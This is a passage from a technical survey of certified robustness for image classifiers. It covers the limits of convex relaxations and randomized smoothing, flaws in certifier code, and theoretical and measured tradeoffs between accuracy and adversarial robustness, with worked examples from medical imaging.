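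The same experiment compared certified radii with the smallest perturbations an attack could find on ten images from each dataset. On the digits, these perturbations were 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radii for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they were 1.5 to 2 times larger for every network. These ratios may somewhat overstate how loose the relaxation is, because the attack may have missed smaller perturbations.

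### Which functions can a relaxation handle exactly?

A designer may be able to choose a network for which the relaxation is exact, but whether such a network exists depends on the relaxation.

Interval bound propagation is the crudest of the certification methods. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider points at 2, 4, 6 and so on along a line, with alternating labels. To certify a network, interval arithmetic must prove that the label stays the same within a distance α of each point. They show that this is impossible for any network with one hidden layer once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points (nine for α = 0.5), even though a robust network of this kind always exists. If the proof must work for every radius up to the one at which the regions around neighbouring points touch, interval arithmetic fails with three points for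 networks of any depth.

Mirman and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they present these theorems as an explanation for the low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was then about 60%. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, restate an earlier theorem that for any continuous function and any error tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds that are accurate to within that tolerance. So if the balls around differently labelled images stay even slightly apart, there is a network that intervals can certify. The three-point theorem does not rule out such a network, though the network may be enormous and training may never find it.

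The triangle relaxation is more precise, and for functions of a single variable it can handle every convex piecewise linear function exactly, which intervals cannot. With two variables it already fails on the maximum of two numbers. A network can compute this as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

A ReLU network can compute the maximum of two inputs as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the input to the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU's output above by (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which can be as large as 1.5, while the function's true maximum is 1. Rewriting the network doesn't help, because Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computes this function in a way that the triangle relaxation can bound exactly on every box. The failure is surprising because the function never decreases in either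 input, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range there.

The relaxation fails here because it bounds the ReLU's output using only the difference x₁ − x₂, without using x₂ itself. A relaxation that uses both can bound the output by 1 − x₂, and adding x₂ then gives an upper bound of exactly 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) tightens the bounds on single neurons without considering several neurons jointly, and its fast algorithm certifies more than the best possible algorithm limited by the original barrier.

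Multi-neuron relaxations bound several neurons jointly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even these cannot be exact for all networks. Their example network takes two inputs between −1 and 1. Its first layer maps the square of possible inputs to points (u₁, u₂) that form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that reach (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose smallest value on this set is 1.

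A convex region that contains the tips of both spikes also contains the point halfway between them, (1, 1). The network cannot reach that point, but the function is 0 there, so the relaxation gives a lower bound of at most 0. If the network's answer depends on whether the value exceeds 0.5, the answer is robust over the whole square, but the relaxation cannot prove it.

Relaxing several layers together does not remove the problem. Mao and colleagues show that for any fraction of the layers less than all of them, even the best relaxation that treats that fraction jointly is imprecise on some network, and the error can be arbitrarily large. They build such a network by taking an example like the one above and inserting layers that leave their input unchanged between its two halves, until no jointly relaxed group of layers covers both.

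The paper also gives two ways around the barrier. Every ReLU network has an equivalent that a multi-neuron relaxation can bound exactly, but the paper's construction requires the exact bounds that the verifier is meant to compute. The practical way is to split the inputs into pieces that remain convex at every layer. Multi-neuron relaxations never need more pieces than single-neuron ones, and on one example they need exponentially fewer. According to the paper, all current branch-and-bound verifiers use single-neuron relaxations on their pieces, so switching to multi-neuron relaxations could improve them, although each bound would take more computation.

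### Why smoothing certifies so little per pixel

Randomized smoothing avoids these problems because its proof treats the network as a black box. However, it naturally guarantees an ℓ2 radius, and many attacks change every pixel slightly. Changing each of an image's d colour values by ε produces a change of ℓ2 length ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d.

The table shows this for several image sizes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the smallest noise level σ that could certify a change of 2/255 in every value, even if all 100,000 votes agreed. These values use the sampling cap of 3.81σ from the previous section.

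| Image | √d | ℓ∞ radius from an ℓ2 radius of 1 | σ needed for 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 colour (CIFAR-10) | 55 | 4.6/255 | 0.11 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 388 | 0.66/255 | 0.80 |
| 512 × 512 greyscale | 512 | 0.50/255 | 1.05 |
| 4,000 × 3,000 greyscale | 3,464 | 0.07/255 | 7.1 |

The last row corresponds to an image roughly the size of a full-resolution mammogram. At that size, the noise would have a standard deviation seven times the whole range from black to white. Finlayson and Kohane's 2018 attack changed values by up to 0.02, which can add up to an ℓ2 length of 7.8 on a 224 by 224 colour image. In the earlier ImageNet results, the best certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of only 2 was 24.0%.

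Three groups showed in 2020 that replacing Gaussian noise, which suits the ℓ2 norm, with another kind of noise cannot help much for ℓ∞. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues assume that each pixel receives independent noise from the same distribution. For a wide class of such distributions, they prove that the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

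Suppose the noise on each pixel is independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The average noise over all d pixels has a standard deviation of only s/√d, because most of the noise cancels out. But an attacker who adds ε to every pixel shifts the average brightness by the full ε.

Suppose a base classifier answers "benign" whenever the average brightness of the noisy copy is less than ε/2 above that of the original image. If ε = 10s/√d, this threshold is five standard deviations above the original average and five below the altered one. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, "benign" gets at least 96% of the votes before the attack and at most 4% after it. A certificate based only on the vote share must also hold for this classifier, so a 96% vote cannot certify a radius of 10s/√d. Gaussian noise already certifies 1.75s/√d at that vote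 share, so other independent noise could increase the radius by at most a factor of about six.

Blum, Dick and colleagues drop the assumption of independence in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They prove that any noise distribution that certifies an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier must give at least 99% of the pixels noise with a standard deviation proportional to ε√d or larger. The constant depends on the gap between the top two vote shares. Yang, Duan and colleagues reach the same rate by a different proof in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. They show that in high dimensions, certificates based only on vote shares cannot achieve useful accuracy once the ℓ∞ radius is on the order of 1/√d.

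### Ways round the dimension limit

The √d factor overstates the loss in radius when the extra pixels carry no new information. Copying each pixel of an image into a block of four doubles √d, but a classifier can average each block, which halves the noise. It can therefore tolerate twice the σ, and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Higher resolution reduces the ℓ∞ radius only to the extent that the classifier needs the fine detail.

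Projecting the image to a lower dimension before adding noise can increase the certified ℓ∞ radius. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224 by 224 colour image into one of 56 by 56 and reduces √d, where d is the number of input values, from 388 to 97. Averaging never increases the largest pixel change, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 on the small image guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 2.6/255 on the original, four times what the same ℓ2 radius guarantees without averaging. But the classifier loses fine detail. A dog would still be recognisable, but the tiny calcium deposits that can be the only sign of an early breast cancer might disappear.

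Adapting the noise to each image, as Sun and colleagues do, helps less because converting any certified radius from ℓ₂ to ℓ∞ still divides it by √d.

Networks built to be certified can avoid the factor only if they bound their Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz bound. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the vote shares gives a function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ in ℓ2, whatever the base classifier. LipNeXt's Lipschitz bound is also in ℓ2, so it needs the same conversion to ℓ∞. SortNet, which has the best result at 8/255 in the earlier CIFAR-10 table, bounds its Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞ directly, so it needs no conversion and the smoothing theorems do not apply to it.

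### Rounding errors and faulty certifiers

These proofs assume real-number arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* describes attacks that exploit the difference. They search near the edge of a certified ball for an input where rounding flips the answer, and they succeed even against linear classifiers, for which the radius formula is exact. The proposed fix is to compute an interval for every quantity, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up, so that the true value always lies inside.

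Mistakes in the certifier can do far more damage. Tobler, Syeda and Murray examined the reference implementation of GloRo, a method for training Lipschitz-bounded networks, and found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration on handwritten digits, according to Brau and colleagues, the program certified a network as robust on 98.42% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples within that radius were plentiful. Tobler, Syeda and Murray then wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about its programs.

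Another common flaw is in how programs estimate Lipschitz constants. The usual algorithm, the power method, approaches a layer's true constant from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 20 layers, the radius is 22% too large. Gram iteration, a newer algorithm, approaches the constant from above, so stopping early makes the radius smaller but still valid.

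Low-precision arithmetic can also make the certified radii too large. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, but their certificates depend on every weight matrix being exactly orthogonal. Each of the 32 blocks in their large networks applies three such matrices. If rounding made each matrix stretch its input by just 0.1%, the network's overall Lipschitz constant would be 1.10 instead of 1, and the true radii would be about 9% smaller than stated. The designers could correct for this by computing an upper bound on the constant in high precision after training, and the loss in radius would be modest.

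### Which limits could better methods overcome?

Rounding errors and faulty code are engineering problems with known repairs. The other limits are theorems, but some are easier to work around than others. The hardness of verification and the convex barriers mean that each method fails on some network, but a designer can train a different one. The digit classifier with certified training shows how far this can close the gap. The dimension limit on smoothing holds for every base classifier, so training cannot remove it. Avoiding it requires a certificate that uses more than the vote shares, or a classifier that ignores fine detail.

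Lipschitz-bounded networks appear to have no comparable limit, at least for two classes. Any robust two-class classifier can use as its score the distance from the input to the boundary between the classes, negative on one side. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the radius it certifies is exactly the true radius. Brau and colleagues cite theorems showing that suitable networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any such function as closely as desired, though researchers have proved this only for networks with a single output.

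Finding these networks is still difficult, but using larger ones helps. At an ℓ2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest width. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers made almost no difference.

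## Must a classifier lose accuracy to become robust?

Better proofs and networks can make more answers certifiable, but whether a robust classifier can also be accurate depends on the images and their labels.

Robustness and accuracy trade off only if the classifier with the highest robust accuracy has lower standard accuracy than some other classifier. A gap between one classifier's standard and robust accuracy does not by itself show a tradeoff, because a classifier's robust accuracy can never exceed its standard accuracy.

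### One reliable feature and many faint ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution for which the tradeoff is provable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is ηy plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

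If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single faint feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct with probability Φ(3), or 99.87%. The first feature alone gives 95% accuracy, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the faint features.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each faint feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, giving it exactly the distribution it has in the other class. The average then has the correct sign only 0.13% of the time. The first feature is still reliable, since a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

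Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) at this radius. To prove this, they compare attacked inputs with unaltered ones. Let a be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose first feature is correct, and b its error rate on those whose first feature is wrong. The standard error is then pa + (1 − p)b, which is at most δ.

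After the attack, an input with label +1 and a correct first feature has the same distribution as an unaltered input with label −1 and a wrong first feature. A classifier that usually gets those unaltered inputs right will therefore usually answer −1 on the attacked input, which is wrong. It classifies the attacked input correctly only when it would misclassify the matching unaltered one, which happens with probability b, averaged over both labels. By the same reasoning, it classifies attacked inputs with a wrong first feature correctly with probability a. Robust accuracy is therefore at most pb + (1 − p)a. Because p is at least 1/2, this bound is no more than p/(1 − p) times the standard error, which gives the cap.

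With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the first feature achieves both.

This cap applies to any classifier, even a deep network with unlimited training data, because the proof assumes nothing about the classifier's form. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes the result more narrowly, as one about linear classifiers.

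The cap depends on the radius. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.01, the average of the faint features still has a robust accuracy of Φ(2), or 97.7%, and the conflict between accuracy and robustness almost disappears. The theorem does not establish whether real images have this structure. A medical classifier would face the same conflict if thousands of faint differences in texture predicted cancer better than any visible sign.

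### Two Gaussian classes

A simpler model has one measurement per patient. The measurement is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and its mean is −μ for healthy patients and μ for diseased patients. If the classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier puts its threshold at zero, and its standard accuracy is Φ(μ/σ). An attacker can move each measurement by ε towards the threshold, so robust accuracy is Φ((μ − ε)/σ). With μ = 2, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, standard accuracy is 97.7% and robust accuracy is 93.3%.

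No other classifier is more accurate or more robust, so there is a gap between the two measures but no tradeoff. The same threshold is best whether or not an attack is likely.

Unequal class sizes change this, as Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved. Let π be the share of diseased patients, let q = ln((1 − π)/π), and set σ = 1. For any ε below μ, the two best thresholds are

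most accurate: q / (2μ)  most robust: q / (2(μ − ε)).

For a threshold classifier, an attack of size ε has the same effect as moving each class mean towards the other by ε. The most robust threshold therefore comes from the ordinary formula with μ − ε in place of μ. Dobriban and colleagues show that no other kind of classifier does better. An attack expands the region where a classifier makes mistakes by ε in every direction. Their proof uses the fact that, among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian, a half-space gains the least probability from this expansion.

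The paper illustrates the tradeoff with π = 0.2, μ = 1 and ε = 0.5. The formulas give these results for each class.

| | Most accurate threshold (0.69) | Most robust threshold (1.39) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 88.8% | 86.3% |
| Robust accuracy | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Sensitivity | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Specificity | 95.5% | 99.1% |
| Sensitivity under attack | 42.4% | 18.8% |

The classifier with the higher robust accuracy misses far more patients than the other one, even under attack. It scores higher because healthy people outnumber patients four to one, so robust accuracy depends more on keeping healthy people's results correct under attack.

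At the 0.5% prevalence of the earlier screening example, with μ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the most robust threshold lowers standard accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points but reduces sensitivity from 75% to 59%.

In this model, the tradeoff comes from maximising plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy weights both classes equally, which sets q and both thresholds to zero. Fixing the required sensitivity also leaves no choice of threshold, since only one achieves it. But if a hospital gives missed cancers more weight than false alarms and minimises the weighted total of errors, the unequal weights act like unequal class sizes, and the two best thresholds differ again unless the weights cancel the class imbalance.

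A third class can make the change more abrupt. Dobriban and colleagues place three classes at −μ, 0 and μ, with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. The most accurate classifier assigns an interval around zero to the middle class. In one case they show, a classifier that never predicts the middle class has higher robust accuracy. Similarly, a robust classifier for a disease with an intermediate grade could never predict that grade.

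### Equal classes with unequal noise

Equal class sizes do not guarantee that the tradeoff disappears. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, uses a formula from earlier work for the most robust classifier when features have different amounts of noise. If feature i has class means of ±μᵢ and independent noise with variance λᵢ, its best weight against an ℓ2 attack is

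wᵢ = μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ),

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the radius. The most accurate classifier uses μᵢ/λᵢ, so it gives a large weight to any feature with little noise, even if the difference between the classes is tiny. As τ grows, this advantage shrinks and the weights depend more on the size of the difference.

Suppose that a visible sign has means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1, while a faint texture has means of ±0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Used alone, the texture classifies 99.9% of cases correctly and the sign 97.7%. For an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, τ is about 0.26.

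| Classifier | Weight on visible sign | Weight on texture | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 2 | 30 | 99.98% | 28.6% |
| Most robust | 1.59 | 1.13 | 98.6% | 94.5% |

Giving up 1.4 points of standard accuracy gains 66 points of robust accuracy, a trade most designers would accept. This example is a smaller version of the Tsipras construction, with one precise, faint feature in place of 10,000 noisy ones.

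Kumano's analysis also shows that the two classifiers coincide if and only if the noise is equally strong in every direction in which the class means differ. Otherwise, they differ at every positive radius, even with unlimited training data. Noise in real images is very unlikely to be equal in all of those directions, so Gaussian models normally have some tradeoff.

### Wrong answers and unstable answers

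Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that are within ε of its decision boundary, where a perturbation can change the answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 moles, 900 answers were correct and 600 of those were also robust, so the natural error is 10%, the boundary error is 30% and the robust error is 40%.

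This equation holds for every classifier, so it does not by itself prove a tradeoff. Zhang and colleagues give an example where its two parts conflict. Inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes is always right on unperturbed inputs, but its robust accuracy is zero because every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time and its answer never changes, so its ordinary and robust accuracy are both 50%.

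No classifier can have higher robust accuracy on the stripes. Two inputs exactly ε apart have opposite labels, but a classifier that is robust at one must give the other the same label, so it can be both correct and robust on at most one of them. Each input's position determines its label, so no input is ambiguous. The classes only need to lie close together for a tradeoff to arise.

Zhang and colleagues turned the decomposition into a training method called TRADES. Its loss has one term for the error on the unaltered image and another for the largest change in the network's output within the ball. The second term ignores the label, so a constant classifier would minimise it. The parameter λ controls the balance between the two terms. On the striped data, a very large λ leads to the classifier that follows the stripes, and a very small one leads to the constant classifier.

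### How the cost shrinks with the radius

These examples all use a radius that is large compared with the differences between the classes. Morris and colleagues study the case where the radius, ε, approaches zero. They assume that the density of each class varies smoothly near the most accurate boundary and that one class overtakes the other at a definite rate across it. Under these assumptions, if the classifier can take any form, the most robust boundary lies within a constant times √ε of the most accurate one, or within a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth.

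In the smooth case, the loss of accuracy can be derived from these distances between boundaries. The two classifiers disagree only in a strip whose width is proportional to ε. Inside that strip the two classes are almost equally common, and the difference between them is also at most proportional to ε. Standard accuracy therefore falls by an amount on the order of ε². In Dobriban and colleagues' example, reducing the radius from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the loss of standard accuracy from 2.5 points to about 0.01 points.

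This result does not contradict the Tsipras cap, because a change can be small for each feature but large overall. Changing 10,000 features by 0.06 each produces an ℓ2 change of 6, which is the distance between the two class means on the faint features. Morris and colleagues note that their constants also typically grow with the number of dimensions. Nobody knows how small the radius must be for the loss of accuracy to be negligible on images with thousands of pixels.

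### The case against an unavoidable tradeoff

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They call classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such classes, they prove that some classifier is correct on every input and at every point within distance r of it.

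Their classifier measures the distance from an image to each class and chooses the nearest class. A cat image is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. Moving the image by at most r changes each distance by at most r. The distance to the cat class is still at most r and every other distance is at least r, so the classifier still answers "cat". This limit on how fast the distances change also gives the classifier the Lipschitz property required for a certificate.

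To find out whether real classes are this far apart, Yang and colleagues computed the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. They used four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. A classifier can be both robust and accurate at radius ε only if the smallest distance is at least 2ε.

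| Dataset | Usual attack radius ε | 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is above 2ε after removing a few images. SVHN contained one image twice with different labels and one very noisy image. The reduced ImageNet contained three such duplicate pairs and two noisy images.

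Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the tradeoff. The most robust networks in their experiments did much better on training images than on test images, which suggests they had not learned rules that carry over to new images. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced this gap and improved test accuracy with and without an attack.

### What nearest-neighbour distances can show

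The theorem about separated classes is correct, but it concerns all the images that could occur, while the measurements cover only a finite sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that any close pairs of images from different classes must be rare, because none appear in the test sets. They therefore still expect high accuracy and robustness on those sets.

The Tsipras distribution shows that the rarity of close pairs from opposite classes is not enough to rule out a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. If we draw one input from each class, with 10,000 faint features as before, the difference between them in any one faint feature has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The probability that all 10,000 differences are below 3 is around 10⁻¹⁵⁰. A sample of 50,000 inputs contains at most 625 million pairs from opposite classes, so even the closest pair will almost certainly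 be more than 3 apart in ℓ∞, well above the 0.12 that the separation argument requires.

These data would therefore pass Yang and colleagues' test far more easily than CIFAR-10 does, even though a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy on them. The attack moves an input to a point typical of the other class. In 10,000 dimensions there are so many such points that a sample almost never contains an input near any particular one.

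The measurements show that some function is both accurate and robust on all the images in these datasets. But constructing that function from the theorem requires the labels of the test images, which a learner does not have. The measurements rule out a tradeoff forced by the particular images in a benchmark, but the distribution those images came from could still force one.

The way people label everyday photographs is a better reason to expect separation. They label a photograph as a cat because they see a cat, and changing each pixel by up to 8/255 rarely alters what they see. The true label should therefore stay the same throughout the ball, except for photographs that people find ambiguous.

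This reasoning is weaker for medical images when the label comes from a biopsy or later follow-up. A pattern too faint for a radiologist to see could still help predict the diagnosis, and a small perturbation could erase it. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that classifiers outperform people on some benchmarks because they use brittle features that people ignore. If a medical classifier outperforms radiologists for that reason, making it robust could remove its advantage.

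### Measured losses of accuracy

Several experiments in 2018, before most current methods existed, suggested a tradeoff. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller perturbations were enough to fool the more accurate ones. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks of the same type on CIFAR-10 against attacks of increasing size. Standard accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training and fell to 89.6% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255.

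Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the accuracy of 186 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to resist attacks, with that of ordinary networks of the same architecture. Papers on robust training usually omit the ordinary network's accuracy, so Bunzel collected those figures from original papers and public code collections. The losses below are average differences in standard accuracy, in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

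| Setting | Networks | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 networks) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 networks) |

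Bunzel found a match for 184 of the networks, but 94 of these matches are proxies that use the accuracy of a related architecture because nobody had published the exact figure. For instance, the baseline for the large WideResNet-70-16 comes from the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. Using only exact matches changes the CIFAR-100 average the most, but only ten CIFAR-100 networks have one. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ setting also used extra training data, which probably raised their standard accuracy and made the loss look smaller.

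The measured losses do not show that a loss is unavoidable. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard in the ℓ∞ setting, from 2024, has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and an accuracy of 75.3% under attack at radius 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues' 2018 network had a standard accuracy of 79.6% and an accuracy of 41.9% under a weaker attack at the same radius. Both figures rose, so a large part of the 2018 loss came from the network, the training method or the amount of data. The leaderboard has no networks newer than 2024, so the gap may have narrowed further since then.

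These networks have no certificates. At the same CIFAR-10 radius, their average standard accuracy is more than 30 points above that of AD-CERT and SortNet, the certified classifiers in the earlier table. Making robustness provable therefore seems to cause most of the loss in standard accuracy that certified classifiers show at this radius.

### Which tradeoffs survive unlimited data?

With unlimited data, a learner could determine the distribution exactly, so a tradeoff remains only if the most accurate classifier and the most robust one still differ. They differ in the Tsipras construction, on the striped data, and in Gaussian models with unequal noise. They also differ for unequal Gaussian classes if the goal is plain accuracy. Kumano proves that for Gaussian classes with unequal noise, the robust error of his models stays a fixed amount above the lowest possible if they train only on unaltered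 inputs, however many are used.

If the classes are separated by at least 2ε, a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy, although a learner with too few images may still fail to find such a classifier. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) addresses the loss from having too few images by adding unlabelled ones, after an ordinary network has labelled them. Training itself can also cause a loss. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found that robust training fits the hardest images only by memorising them, and that leaving some of them out improves accuracy under attack.

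Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set, which is the most direct way to distinguish a shortage of data from a lasting tradeoff. With few handwritten digits, robust training improved standard accuracy because the attacked copies served as extra examples. As the training sets grew, the benefit shrank, and the robust networks fell behind the ordinary ones. If a shortage of data alone caused the loss in accuracy, the loss would shrink as images were added.

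That is evidence for a lasting tradeoff at those radii, but only for the networks and training methods of 2018 and datasets of ordinary size. The same experiment would be worth running on medical images. If the loss of accuracy shrinks steadily as the dataset grows, more images should help. If it levels off above zero, the cause could be either the images or the training method, and only finding a better method could show which.

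## Does ambiguity in the data put a ceiling on certified accuracy?

Better training can recover lost accuracy only up to any limit set by the images. Several groups have tried to calculate that limit independently of any particular network. Certified accuracy never exceeds robust accuracy, so any ceiling on robust accuracy also applies to certified accuracy.

### Pairs of images that conflict

Two images with different labels conflict if they are at most 2ε apart. The image halfway between them then lies within ε of both, and any label a classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. A classifier can therefore be correct and robust on at most one image of each conflicting pair.

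In a small example, eight patients have one measurement each and the radius is 0.5, so two measurements from opposite classes conflict if they differ by at most 1.

| Class | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 5.0 |
| Diseased | 3.8, 4.5, 5.6, 7.0 |

The three conflicting pairs are 3.0 with 3.8, 5.0 with 4.5, and 5.0 with 5.6. The last two share the patient at 5.0, so the largest set of pairs with no patient in common has two pairs. Any classifier makes at least one robust error on each of those two pairs, so it makes at least two errors among the eight patients. A threshold at 2.9 makes exactly two, on the healthy patients at 3.0 and 5.0. The highest possible robust accuracy is therefore 75%, although a classifier could reach 100% standard accuracy because no two measurements coincide.

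The bound is exact for any finite set of images with two classes. By a theorem of graph theory, the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no image equals the smallest number of images whose removal leaves no conflicts. A classifier can therefore answer correctly throughout the ball around every image except those removed.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extended this result from finite sets to probability distributions. The extension imagines moving the probability of the healthy class onto the diseased class. Moving it by at most 2ε is free, and any share that has to travel further costs its own size. The smallest possible total cost is D_ε. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a simpler proof that for two equally common classes

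lowest robust error = ½ × (1 − D_ε).

In the example, half of the healthy class can be matched without adding to D_ε, so D_ε is 0.5 and the lowest robust error is 25%. At radius zero, only identical images can be matched this way, and the formula gives the Bayes error. For the equal Gaussian classes of the previous section, the formula gives the error of the threshold at zero.

Counting pairs also works when the classes differ in size. The first section's example has 1,000 mole photographs, of which 200 are borderline. Each of the 60 malignant moles in the borderline group conflicts with a different benign one at distance zero, which accounts for the Bayes error of 6%. If, at some radius, each of 30 plainly malignant moles also conflicts with a different plainly benign one, the lowest robust error rises to 9%.

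This limit on accuracy does not determine which patients bear the errors. A classifier that must catch all 160 cancers under attack cannot clear any of the 140 borderline benign moles or the 30 plainly benign ones. It can therefore clear at most 670 of the 840 benign moles, a specificity of 79.8%.

### What matching finds in real images

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the matching to two classes from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They took 2,000 training images per class, measured the distance between every pair from opposite classes, and ran a standard matching algorithm on the conflicts. The main results are for ℓ2 because the classes were so far apart in ℓ∞ that the bounds were not very informative.

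As the radius grew, networks trained on attacked images fell further behind the bound, especially on CIFAR-10, where training no longer converged beyond an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. Some function reaches the bound on those 4,000 images, but training failed to find it.

For new images, the ceiling from matching is too high on average, and may be far too high. Matching finds the best classifier for one particular sample. Any fixed classifier has the same expected error on a random sample as on the whole distribution, so the best classifier for the sample does at least as well on that sample, on average, as any classifier can do on new images.

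A ceiling estimated by matching can be far too high. An extreme example is a dataset of pure static, in which each image has 3,072 independent colour values, uniform between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides each label. No classifier can be right more than half the time on such data. But at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, two of these images conflict with a probability below 10⁻²⁸⁰⁰, so a sample would contain no conflicts and matching would give a ceiling of 100% instead of 50%. Real photographs have far more structure than static, so the bias is probably smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

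### Small error regions with large neighbourhoods

Another approach uses the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The inputs that a classifier gets wrong form its error region, and an attacker can succeed from any input within ε of that region. In many high-dimensional distributions, the neighbourhood of even a small region contains almost all inputs, an effect called concentration of measure.

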